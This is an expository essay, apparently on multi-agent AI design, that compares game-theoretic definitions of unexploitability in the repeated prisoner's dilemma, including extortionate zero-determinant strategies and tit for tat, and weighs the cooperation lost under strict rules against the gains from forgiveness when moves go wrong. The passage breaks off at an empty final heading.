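# What demanding strict unexploitability from AI agents costs in cooperation

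## What it means for an agent to be exploited

In game theory, one agent exploits another when it profits from the way the other behaves and leaves the other worse off. For example, a seller who learns that a certain buyer always accepts the second offer can exploit that buyer by making the second offer a bad one. Exploitation is a bigger worry for software agents than for people, because a program deals with many strangers and behaves the same way with all of them, so a partner that finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. A designer can respond with strict unexploitability, which guarantees that no possible partner will ever take advantage of the agent, even slightly. But most cooperation carries some risk that the other side will not do its part, so an agent that accepts no such risk has to turn away partners who meant well.

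The demand has become a practical one for agents built on language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that developers are already building infrastructure for agents from different organisations to deal with one another, while the usual training treats every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. For them, an agent is robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. As a working definition this is sensible but loose, since it leaves open how much the agent may lose before it has its evidence. Game theorists have sharper definitions, and the trouble is that they have several. (Philosophers of probability also call an agent exploitable when it would accept a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss, which is a different idea, about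 the consistency of a single agent's beliefs and preferences.)

### The game and its terms

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3; if both defect, each gets the punishment P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these numbers standard with his computer tournaments.

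| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for the agent, 3 for the other | 0 for the agent, 5 for the other |
| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 for the agent, 1 for the other |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-optimal) when no alternative would improve it for one party without hurting the other. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

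A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. It is also called the maximin value because it is the highest of the strategies' worst-case payoffs. The worst-case average payoff is 1 for defecting, 0 for cooperating and 0.5 for tossing a coin between the two, so the security value is 1, the same as P.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. In the 1950s Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play the game for several rounds and saw them grow more cooperative. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) recounts John Nash's objection that this was no longer the same game. In the usual model, each round is followed by another with some probability δ, and the payoffs are averaged by weighting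 each round by the probability that it is reached. In a simpler version the game runs forever, so only the long-run average payoff counts.

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A partner who defects against it in every round gets 5 once and 1 from then on, an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. This is less than the 3 available from steady cooperation when δ exceeds 1/2. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better, with an average of 5/(1 + δ), so tit for tat makes cooperation the best reply only when δ is above 2/3, which means an expected length of more than three rounds. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) derives both conditions. More generally, the folk theorem states that if further rounds are likely enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that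 gives each player at least P can arise in some equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible along with many other outcomes, including lopsided ones.

The last ingredient is noise, meaning errors in carrying out an action (implementation errors) or in observing one (perception errors). *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes how, under noise, a player has to forgive a partner's accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without knowing which kind it has just seen.

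### Four meanings of "never exploited"

Exploitability has a fairly clear meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition covers only these games. By the minimax theorem, each such game has a value, which is the payoff that one player can secure and that the other can hold it to. A strategy has zero exploitability exactly when its worst-case payoff reaches that value. If the game is also symmetric, like a fair match of two-player poker, the value is zero, so an agent that secures it never ends up behind in expectation, and no opponent can expect to profit from playing against it. The same guarantee covers both properties here, but they become separate guarantees in games where both players can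 gain together.

The most modest test, the security test, requires that the agent never average less than its security value. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, note that researchers on multi-agent learning call this property safety. It concerns only the agent's own payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that the guarantee is only a minimum, and that what a cautious player receives depends on what the other player does. The payoff can be much higher than the minimum, but it can also be part of a very unequal deal. For example, an agent might cooperate in every round, let its partner defect in every second one, and turn to permanent defection only if the partner defects more often. The agent then averages 1.5 and its partner averages 4, but the agent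 still passes the test because its security value is 1.

A second meaning is comparative. An agent passes the rival test if it uses a rival strategy, one that never earns less in the long run than its partner, whoever the partner is. Other authors use "competitive", "unbeatable" or "defensible" for much the same property. Only the gap between the payoffs counts, not their level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if each payoff is replaced by the difference between the two players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both become 0 for each side, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector +5 and the cooperator −5. This removes the two extra points that each player gets from cooperating, and with them any reason to cooperate. A player can take the milder attitude of caring about its absolute payoff and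 treating "never behind" as a side condition, but that condition still takes no account of the gains from cooperation.

The strictest meaning comes from program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. This is the sucker test, since an agent that passes it never receives the sucker's payoff. Some programs pass and still cooperate. The simplest cooperates only with an exact copy of its own code, while a cleverer one, FairBot, cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate in return.

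Outside program games, two players move at the same time and neither can inspect the other. If an agent has any chance of cooperating in some round of a repeated game, there is a possible partner that plays along until that round and then defects. To pass the sucker test, an agent must never cooperate with a defector, whoever the partner is, so it must never cooperate at all.

The remaining meaning, the incentive sense, concerns what the partner gains rather than what the agent loses. An agent is non-exploitable in this sense if nobody can gain by taking advantage of it, even if the agent itself loses. DiGiovanni and Tewari formalise this by comparing payoffs with those of a fair bargain. Roughly, an agent is exploitable if a partner can earn more than its own fair share from a policy that keeps the agent well below a fair payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fair bargain gives each player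 3, so the test is whether any partner can, by any means, average more than 3.

Under this test, the counterpart of the rival is the partner strategy, which cooperates fully with its own kind and never lets anyone earn more than R by defecting against it. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) equivalently requires a partner strategy to be nice, meaning never the first to defect, and to sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. The 2015 definition by Hilbe and colleagues is slightly stricter, because it also excludes strategies that let a defecting player get exactly R while the agent gets less.

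An agent can satisfy every test at once in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection both protects the agent and punishes its partner. In other games, protecting oneself and punishing one's partner require different moves. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or holds firm. If both yield, each gets 0.5. If one yields and the other holds firm, the yielder gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If both hold firm, both get 0. The security value is 0.25, which a player can guarantee by yielding. The fair bargain is to take turns yielding, which gives each player an average of 0.625.

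Against a bully that holds firm in every round, the agent must yield every time to average its security value. The bully then gets 1 per round and has every reason to continue. If the agent instead sticks to its half of the turn-taking and yields only every second round, the bully averages 0.5, less than it would get by taking turns, so it no longer benefits from bullying. But the agent then averages only 0.125, half its security value. No behaviour passes both the security test and the incentive test against this opponent. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore exclude opponents that would profit from LAFF's caution from their algorithm's worst-case guarantee.

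### Five strategies under the four tests

The tests also give different results for the standard prisoner's dilemma strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. Generous tit for tat is like tit for tat, except that it cooperates with probability q (0.1 here) after its partner defects. The table assumes an infinitely repeated game without noise. The security and rival tests use long-run averages, while the sucker test applies to every round.

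| Strategy | Security test: never averages below 1 | Rival test: never averages less than its partner | Sucker test: never cooperates while the other defects | Incentive test: no partner averages more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes (a partner gets 1 at most) |
| Always cooperate | Fails (0 against a constant defector) | Fails (0 against 5) | Fails in every round | Fails (a defector gets 5) |
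| Tit for tat | Passes (total shortfall of 1 at most) | Passes (never more than 5 points behind in total) | Fails once against a constant defector | Passes |
| Grim trigger | Passes (total shortfall of 1 at most) | Passes (never more than 5 points behind in total) | Fails once at most | Passes |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.1 | Fails (0.9 against a constant defector) | Fails (0.9 against 1.4) | Fails in about one round in ten against a constant defector | Passes |

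Always defect is the only strategy that passes all four tests. Two copies of it earn 1 point each every round, while two copies of tit for tat, grim trigger or generous tit for tat earn 3 each. A designer who insists that an agent pass all four tests in this game therefore gives up two points a round whenever the agent meets a partner that would have cooperated.

Over a hundred rounds against a constant defector, tit for tat scores 99 points, one fewer than if it had always defected. That difference, P − S, comes from cooperating in the first round. The defector scores 104. No partner can widen this 5-point gap, because tit for tat answers a defection by defecting until the partner cooperates, and cooperating while tit for tat defects gives back the 5 points. The number of sucker's payoffs a strategy receives is a poor measure of harm. A partner that alternates between defection and cooperation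 gives tit for tat the sucker's payoff every second round, so tit for tat does very badly on the sucker test. Yet both players average 2.5 points a round, and the partner would have averaged 3 by always cooperating.

Generous tit for tat appears to do worse. Over a thousand rounds against a constant defector, the agent scores about 900 points, some 100 fewer than it could have secured, while the defector scores about 1,400. The agent's losses keep growing for as long as the match continues. But the defector could have scored 3,000 points by cooperating, so it outscores the agent but ends up about 1,600 points worse off than it could have been. An opponent that cares about its own score would not want to repeat this.

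The incentive test covers every possible partner, including ones with elaborate memories, but a few lines of arithmetic can settle it. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that against a strategy that reacts only to the partner's last move, at least one best reply is always constant cooperation, constant defection or strict alternation, so only these three need checking. Against generous tit for tat with q = 0.1, they earn 3, 1.4 and 2.65 respectively, so the strategy passes. More generosity would make alternation more attractive, but with these payoffs the strategy still passes as long as q is no higher than one third.

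Whether tit for tat and grim trigger pass the first two tests depends heavily on the assumption that the game never ends. If the game instead ends with probability 0.1 after each round, tit for tat averages 0.9 against a constant defector, which averages 1.4. Generous tit for tat failed with the same figures, because in both cases a tenth of the weight falls on the sucker's payoff. Calling tit for tat safe and generous tit for tat exploitable therefore assumes a game long enough to make the first loss negligible.

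If the designer refuses to rely on that, a rival can never be the first to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues prove this for any discounting of the future, however slight. Suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, is a true rival in games of any length. It will cooperate with anyone who cooperates first, but two copies of it defect forever because neither makes the first cooperative move. The 2018 review by Hilbe and colleagues draws the general conclusion: "A world of rivals is a world in which everyone defects." In a game that may end, therefore, no strategy can be both a rival and a partner.

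In a game that repeats forever, a strategy can be both a partner and a rival, and Murase and Baek call such a strategy a friendly rival. Tit for tat and grim trigger both qualify, but only if nobody makes mistakes. When players can make mistakes, the two roles conflict, because a partner has to forgive accidental defections while a rival has to retaliate against every deliberate one.

### Which version a designer needs

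A request for an agent that "cannot be exploited" is therefore ambiguous, because each test rules out different behaviour. Between ordinary players, the sucker test rules out all cooperation. The rival test rules out making the first friendly move in any game that might end, and it rules out lasting forgiveness in every game. The security test, applied to long-run averages, allows a first friendly move but not steady generosity towards a persistent defector. It also allows deals in which the partner takes nearly everything. The incentive test allows generosity, but the agent has to be willing to hurt itself to make bullying unprofitable.

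The choice of test depends largely on what the designer believes about the agent's partners. The security and rival guarantees hold whatever the partner wants, and Hilbe and colleagues see it as a merit that their approach assumes nothing about the other player's motives. The incentive test protects the agent only indirectly, by giving partners a reason not to exploit it, which works only if they notice their own payoffs and respond to them. Generous tit for tat will keep losing a tenth of a point per round to a broken program that defects in every round, or to a spiteful one that is willing to lose 1,600 points so long as the agent loses 100.

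## The case for agents that can never be exploited

An agent that deals with enough strangers will eventually meet a broken or spiteful one, and the incentive test does not protect it from either. Supporters of strict unexploitability therefore want protection that holds whatever the other side wants, knows or can do. The rival test, the version that game theorists have worked out most fully, requires that the agent never earn less than its partner in the long run.

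### Reasons to insist on a guarantee

An agent that can never be exploited does not need to estimate how cooperative its partner is, whereas an agent that adjusts to its partner does, and it can get the estimate wrong. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an agent that estimates how cooperative the other side is and roughly matches it. To make the estimate, the agent needs to know how likely a partner with a given degree of cooperativeness is to act as this one just did, which Baumann calls a very difficult problem in general. An agent that misunderstands the situation, or how its partner sees it, can mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse.

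Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, test a rule against the toughest opponent they can define. This opponent never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience, knows the rule and its opening move, and cares only about getting as far ahead as possible. If this opponent can gain only a small lead, no opponent can gain a large one, including those not yet built.

Those future opponents matter because people look for weaknesses. A rule that loses badly to a clever opponent may do well for years because no such opponent is around, but someone can always invent one. Duersch and colleagues got the idea for their paper from an experiment in which people played against computers running various learning algorithms. The game was a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each decide how much to produce. On average, people easily beat every algorithm except one, which copied whichever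 player had earned more in the previous round. The human players were ordinary experimental subjects, so a determined attacker could presumably do better.

Copying an agent makes any exploitable weakness more serious. Suppose a company runs the same agent in 100,000 negotiations. An outsider who finds a trick worth one point can practise it on one copy and then use it on the rest. This is a strong argument for unexploitability, but it also counts against some strategies that pass the rival test. Tit for tat's 5-point limit, for example, applies to each match separately. If the copies don't share records, an outsider can defect once against each copy and leave, taking 5 points every time while the copies get nothing. To prevent this, the copies would need a shared blacklist, or would have to open by defecting, as suspicious tit for tat does, which would stop them from cooperating with each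 other.

Agents usually act for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests they are supposed to serve, and the principal bears the losses from an agent's generosity. A person may forgive a debt out of kindness, but a purchasing agent that does the same is giving away its employer's money. Similarly, generous tit for tat's steady losses to a constant defector fall on a principal who never agreed to subsidise strangers. This argument works well against unlimited losses but gives much less support to the rival test. A principal who wants cheap steel has little reason to mind if the seller makes the larger profit, unless the two are competitors. An agent that turns down a profitable deal because the other side gains more is also failing its principal.

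The last argument is that soft agents can open a population to defectors. In a population where everyone plays tit for tat and nobody makes mistakes, a player who always cooperates earns the same 3 points as the rest. The number of such players can therefore grow by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A constant defector averages 5 against each unconditional cooperator and 1 against each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators are more than half of the population, the defector averages more than 3 and can spread. Murase and Baek therefore look for strategies that earn strictly more than an unconditional cooperator when the two meet and errors are rare.

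This is a good reason not to build agents that cooperate unconditionally, but it gives little reason to reject agents that forgive some defections and punish others. Tit for tat also allows the drift, so passing the rival test does not prevent it. The argument favours agents that exploit unconditional cooperators, which goes further than refusing to be exploited.

### How a simple strategy can extort

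*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) gave supporters of the strict rule their best example of what a soft agent risks. In it, the computational scientist William Press and the mathematician and physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies because their proof works by making a certain determinant equal zero.

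An extortionate strategy uses this power to claim a fixed multiple of the partner's gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection. With P = 1 and an extortion factor χ, the relation is:

extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

For χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point its partner gains above it. Press and Dyson give a strategy that enforces this ratio. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it cooperated alone, 7/26 after its partner cooperated alone, and 0 after both defected. The table shows where these numbers come from.

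| Previous round | Extortioner's gain above 1 | Partner's gain above 1 | Extortioner's gain minus three times the partner's | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

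Each entry in the last column is the extortioner's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Any positive fraction up to 1/13 would enforce the same relation, but a larger one would make the probability in the second row negative.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this works. From one round to the next, the extortioner's probability of cooperating changes, on average, by 1/26 of the fourth-column number. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so these changes cannot add up to more than 1 in either direction, however long the match lasts. The average change per round therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the average of the fourth column. That column is the extortioner's gain minus three times the partner's, so the extortioner's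 average gain must be exactly three times the partner's. The proof holds however the partner plays. A longer memory does not help the partner either, since Press and Dyson prove that any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores against the extortioner as some strategy that remembers one round.

Now suppose that the partner simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score. If it starts by always defecting, both players score 1 every round, because the extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. If the partner then tries cooperating for one round, it gets 0 instead of 1. The extortioner then starts cooperating with probability 7/26, and if it does, it continues for two rounds on average while the partner defects. The partner can therefore expect 7/13 of a round in which it gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of about 2.15 points. Its net gain is about 1.15 points, so it learns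 to cooperate more often. The extortioner's net gain is about 3.46 points, three times as much.

Since the ratio of the gains is fixed, the partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's too, and it does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The partner averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 points per round, and the extortioner averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner gets almost twice what it got from mutual defection, but much less than the 3 points it would get if both always cooperated, and it cannot raise its score by retaliating.

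Press and Dyson also simulated partners that improve their scores in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs that they plot, the partner ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points against the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every path of small improvements leads to full cooperation, but they found no exception in far more runs. As χ grows, however, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the partner's falls towards 1, which leaves the partner with hardly any reason to cooperate.

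A partner that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both sides worse off, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it. People can also give in. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that people who knew they were playing a computer cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones once they had learned the game.

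A supporter of the strict rule would conclude that maximising one's own payoff is not enough protection. The usual way of training agents treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, which produces agents that give in to extortion. A rival cannot be extorted this way because it never earns less than the extortioner, so a three-to-one split of the gains is possible only if both gain nothing. Tit for tat, for example, holds the extortioner to 1 point a round.

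But tit for tat also earns only 1, while a partner that gives in earns 1.91. Generous tit for tat with q = 0.1 earns about 1.22, and the extortioner earns 1.65 against it. Against an extortioner that never changes, the strict agent therefore avoids an unequal deal but earns less than it would by giving in. Refusing helps the strict agent only if the extortioner notices that it would earn 3 by playing fair and changes its strategy, or if other potential extortioners hear about the refusal and are deterred.

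### Imitation that is almost impossible to beat

An agent can pass the rival test without making such demands, and in many games it only has to copy its opponent. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a rule essentially unbeatable if no opponent can build a total lead greater than the largest possible lead from a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma that limit is 5 points, however long the match lasts and however well the opponent knows the rule.

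They prove that tit for tat has this property in a symmetric two-player game exactly when the game is an exact potential game. For symmetric games, this means that each action can be given a fixed strength so that the payoff gap in any round is the difference between the two actions' strengths. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection has strength 5 and cooperation has strength 0. After the first round, tit for tat plays the opponent's previous action, so the opponent's lead in each round is the strength of its current action minus the strength of its previous one. When these leads are added up, the intermediate strengths cancel, so the opponent's total lead is the strength of its latest action minus the strength of tit for tat's first action, which is at most 5.

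The condition covers every symmetric game with two actions per player, as well as standard models of public goods, shared resources, some kinds of price competition, and Cournot duopoly with linear demand. Outside this class, tit for tat can lose without limit. Duersch and colleagues describe a game with three actions, A, B and C, in which an opponent who keeps cycling from A to B to C gains 8 points on tit for tat every three rounds.

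A more careful imitator, called imitate-if-better, is safe in that three-action game. It copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. It ends up at C, which neither of the other actions beats, and stays there. Duersch and colleagues had already shown that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over this rule only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, a set of actions in which every action loses to another one in the set. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats the action that the imitator is about to copy.

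*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) extends these results by defining a class of games with many players in which an agent that imitates the highest-earning of the others never earns less in the long run than any of them. The simplest example is the public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) considers a player who copies someone in the same role in a different group, as an employee selling apple juice might copy a colleague who sells orange juice. The copier is sure to keep up with the colleague only if the payoff from each action does not depend on what anyone else does. A company's agents would rarely meet that condition when copying one another's tactics across separate negotiations.

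Even where imitation is unbeatable, it may earn little. In the version of Chicken that Duersch and colleagues use, a player who yields gets at least 1 and two players who both hold firm get 0. If the opponent holds firm once, imitate-if-better copies it and then holds firm forever. If the opponent also keeps holding firm, both earn 0 in every round from then on. Imitate-if-better matches its opponent's score in those rounds, but it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point in each by yielding.

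### What remains, and what it earns

A designer who insists on the rival test in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can still choose among several well-known strategies. Murase and Baek list always defect, grim trigger, tit for tat and the extortionate strategies. Some forgiving strategies fail the test, including tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. The next table gives the long-run average payoff that each permitted strategy earns against the others and against an unconditional cooperator, in an endless game without errors. The extortioner uses χ = 3.

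| Agent's strategy | Against always defect | Against grim trigger | Against tit for tat | Against the extortioner | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |

None of the four strategies ever finishes behind, but their earnings differ greatly. Grim trigger and tit for tat cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves. The extortioner earns more than 1 only against the unconditional cooperator, the only player in the table that does not follow the rule.

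Two extortioners each earn only P when they play each other, because each demands a gain above P three times as large as the other's. If one earned any amount above P, the other would have to gain three times that amount, and the first would then have to gain nine times its original gain. Only gains of zero satisfy both demands. The same is true for any pair of extortion factors above 1.

The mathematics of zero-determinant strategies explains why the guarantee does so little to secure a player's earnings. Press and Dyson show that a player using such a strategy can fix its partner's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the partner does. But it cannot fix its own average, because the only strategy that satisfies the equations for doing so repeats its first move forever, which guarantees no particular score. So a player can control how the gains are divided, but their size still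 depends on the partner.

Even a player's control over how payoffs are divided depends on how long the game lasts. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) calculates how likely further rounds must be for a player to enforce an extortionate or generous relation between payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A player can enforce exactly equal payoffs in an endless game by playing tit for tat, but not in one that may end.

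A strategy can win many matches in a tournament and still score poorly. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the result, Dyson commented on a tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. He wrote that the extortionate strategy "scores low and wins high", while a generous relative of it did the opposite. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, later ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and ranked them by average score. Zero-determinant strategies did not reach the top ranks. The researchers suggest this is because these strategies try to exploit everyone and cannot return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong opponent.

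These tournaments still offer some support for the strict rule. The winners showed some extortionate behaviour, though less than many zero-determinant strategies. Strategies that readily cooperated after a partner's defection tended to rank lower. Being somewhat tough helped, as long as the strategy could also cooperate with equally tough strategies.

Extortion can succeed in the long run if extortioners do not have to face each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolution within a single population and found that extortioners persisted only when the population was very small, with about ten players or fewer at the payoffs they used. They then simulated separate populations of hosts and symbionts, with the symbionts adapting faster. The hosts evolved to use extortion and took more than 90% of the gains on average. They did well because they changed slowly and never played against other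 hosts. An extortioner that adapts quickly has an incentive to defect all the time once its partner has learned to cooperate, which destroys the cooperation it depended on.

A software agent with a fixed strategy could be in the hosts' position if it dealt only with customers who learn. But the more widely a company distributes its agent, the more often the agent will meet copies of itself. If the agent is an extortioner, both principals in those meetings earn 1 point a round when they could have earned 3.

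## The case for forgiving agents when mistakes happen

Agents that play tit for tat or grim trigger cooperate fully with copies of themselves as long as nobody makes a mistake. In practice, a payment can fail, a message can arrive late, or one agent can misread what the other did. Supporters of forgiveness argue that strict agents turn such accidents into long conflicts, and lose more in them than a cheat could take from a slightly more forgiving agent.

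### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Consider two agents, A and B, that both play tit for tat. They cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
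| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection. From then on they swap roles every round, and each averages 2.5 points instead of 3.

Only another mistake can break this pattern, and it may make things worse. In each round, one agent is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both agents keep copying each other's defections until the next mistake.

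The long-run result follows from counting these moves between states. Let ε be the probability that an agent's move goes wrong. When both agents are cooperating, a mistake by either one starts an alternation, which happens with probability of about 2ε per round. When both are defecting, a mistake by either one also starts an alternation, again with probability 2ε. An alternation turns into mutual cooperation with probability ε and into mutual defection with probability ε. Over a long match, the pair must enter mutual cooperation as often as it leaves it, so:

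share of time in mutual cooperation × 2ε = share of time in alternation × ε

Alternation therefore takes up twice as much time as mutual cooperation and, by the same reasoning, twice as much as mutual defection. The pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent averages 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 points. (Rounds in which both agents err do not change the shares, because they move the pair from cooperation to defection as often as the reverse.)

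Two tit-for-tat agents that occasionally make mistakes average 2.25 points per move in the long run, whatever the error rate. They would average the same if they tossed a coin for every move. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

A low error rate postpones the damage, though. A move in round t is cooperative if the chain of copied moves leading to it contains an even number of mistakes. This has probability p = (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and each agent's expected payoff in that round is 1 + 3p − p². With an error rate of 1%, the expected payoff is 2.58 points in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is still 2.90 in round 100. The weakness matters most in long relationships and on unreliable channels, and a designer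 whose agents deal with each partner only a few times can largely ignore it.

Mistakes hurt grim trigger much more. When two grim-trigger players meet, the first mistake by either one ends their cooperation for good. The chance that one of them errs in a given round is about 2ε, so cooperation lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds on average, or 50 rounds at an error rate of 1%. After that, each earns about 1.03 points a round, which is 0.03 more than mutual defection pays because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that this explains why two sets of evolutionary simulations gave conflicting results. Grim trigger did well in Bruce Linster's simulations, where strategies never made mistakes, and poorly in Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's, where they did.

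### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat ends these conflicts sooner because it forgives a defection with probability q. An alternation between two such agents lasts 1/q rounds on average, counting the round of the mistake, and each agent loses half a point per round. With 2ε mistakes per round between them, each agent loses about ε/q points per round overall. At an error rate of 1%, forgiving with probability 0.1 raises the average score from 2.25 to 2.91.

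More forgiveness would shorten the conflicts further, but it would also make defection more attractive. Molander calculated how forgiving an agent can be before a partner does better by defecting than by cooperating. The limit has two parts, one for each obvious way to exploit a forgiving agent.

A partner that always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P when it does not, so it averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R as long as

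q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2

A partner can also defect once and then cooperate while the agent decides whether to retaliate. The defection gains it T − R, or 2 points. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S, or 3 points. The trick does not pay if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, or in general if

q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

The safe limit is the smaller of the two, which is 1/3 with these payoffs. The encyclopedia entry has the same formula but wrongly gives the result as 25%. The next table shows the payoffs from different levels of forgiveness. Its second column assumes that 1% of moves go wrong, and the others assume no mistakes.

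| Forgiveness q | Each of two copies | A constant defector | A partner that alternates | The agent against the constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 1.4 | 2.65 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. When an agent raises its forgiveness from 0 to 0.1, it gains 0.66 points a round with a copy of itself and loses 0.1 against a constant defector. Raising it further to 1/3 gains another 0.06 and loses another 0.23. When mistakes are this rare, a designer has little reason to go all the way to the 1/3 limit.

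An agent also has reasons to stay well below the limit on forgiveness. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, it may end before the agent can retaliate, and the limit drops to 1 − 2/(3δ), or 0.26 when δ is 0.9. Mistakes lower the limit too, because an agent that sometimes accidentally defects against cooperators or cooperates with defectors gives its partner less reason to cooperate. If the agent's own moves go wrong with probability ε in an endless game, the limit becomes 1/3 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.32 at an error rate of 1%, 0.21 at 10% and zero at 20%.

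So as mistakes become more common, agents need to forgive more to keep cooperating but can safely forgive less. The case for forgiveness therefore applies only when mistakes are occasional. At an error rate of 10%, two agents with q = 0.1 average only about 2.5 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that as the error rate approaches one half, tit for tat becomes indistinguishable from random play, and the best reply to random play is to defect every time.

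### Whether a forgiving agent is exploited

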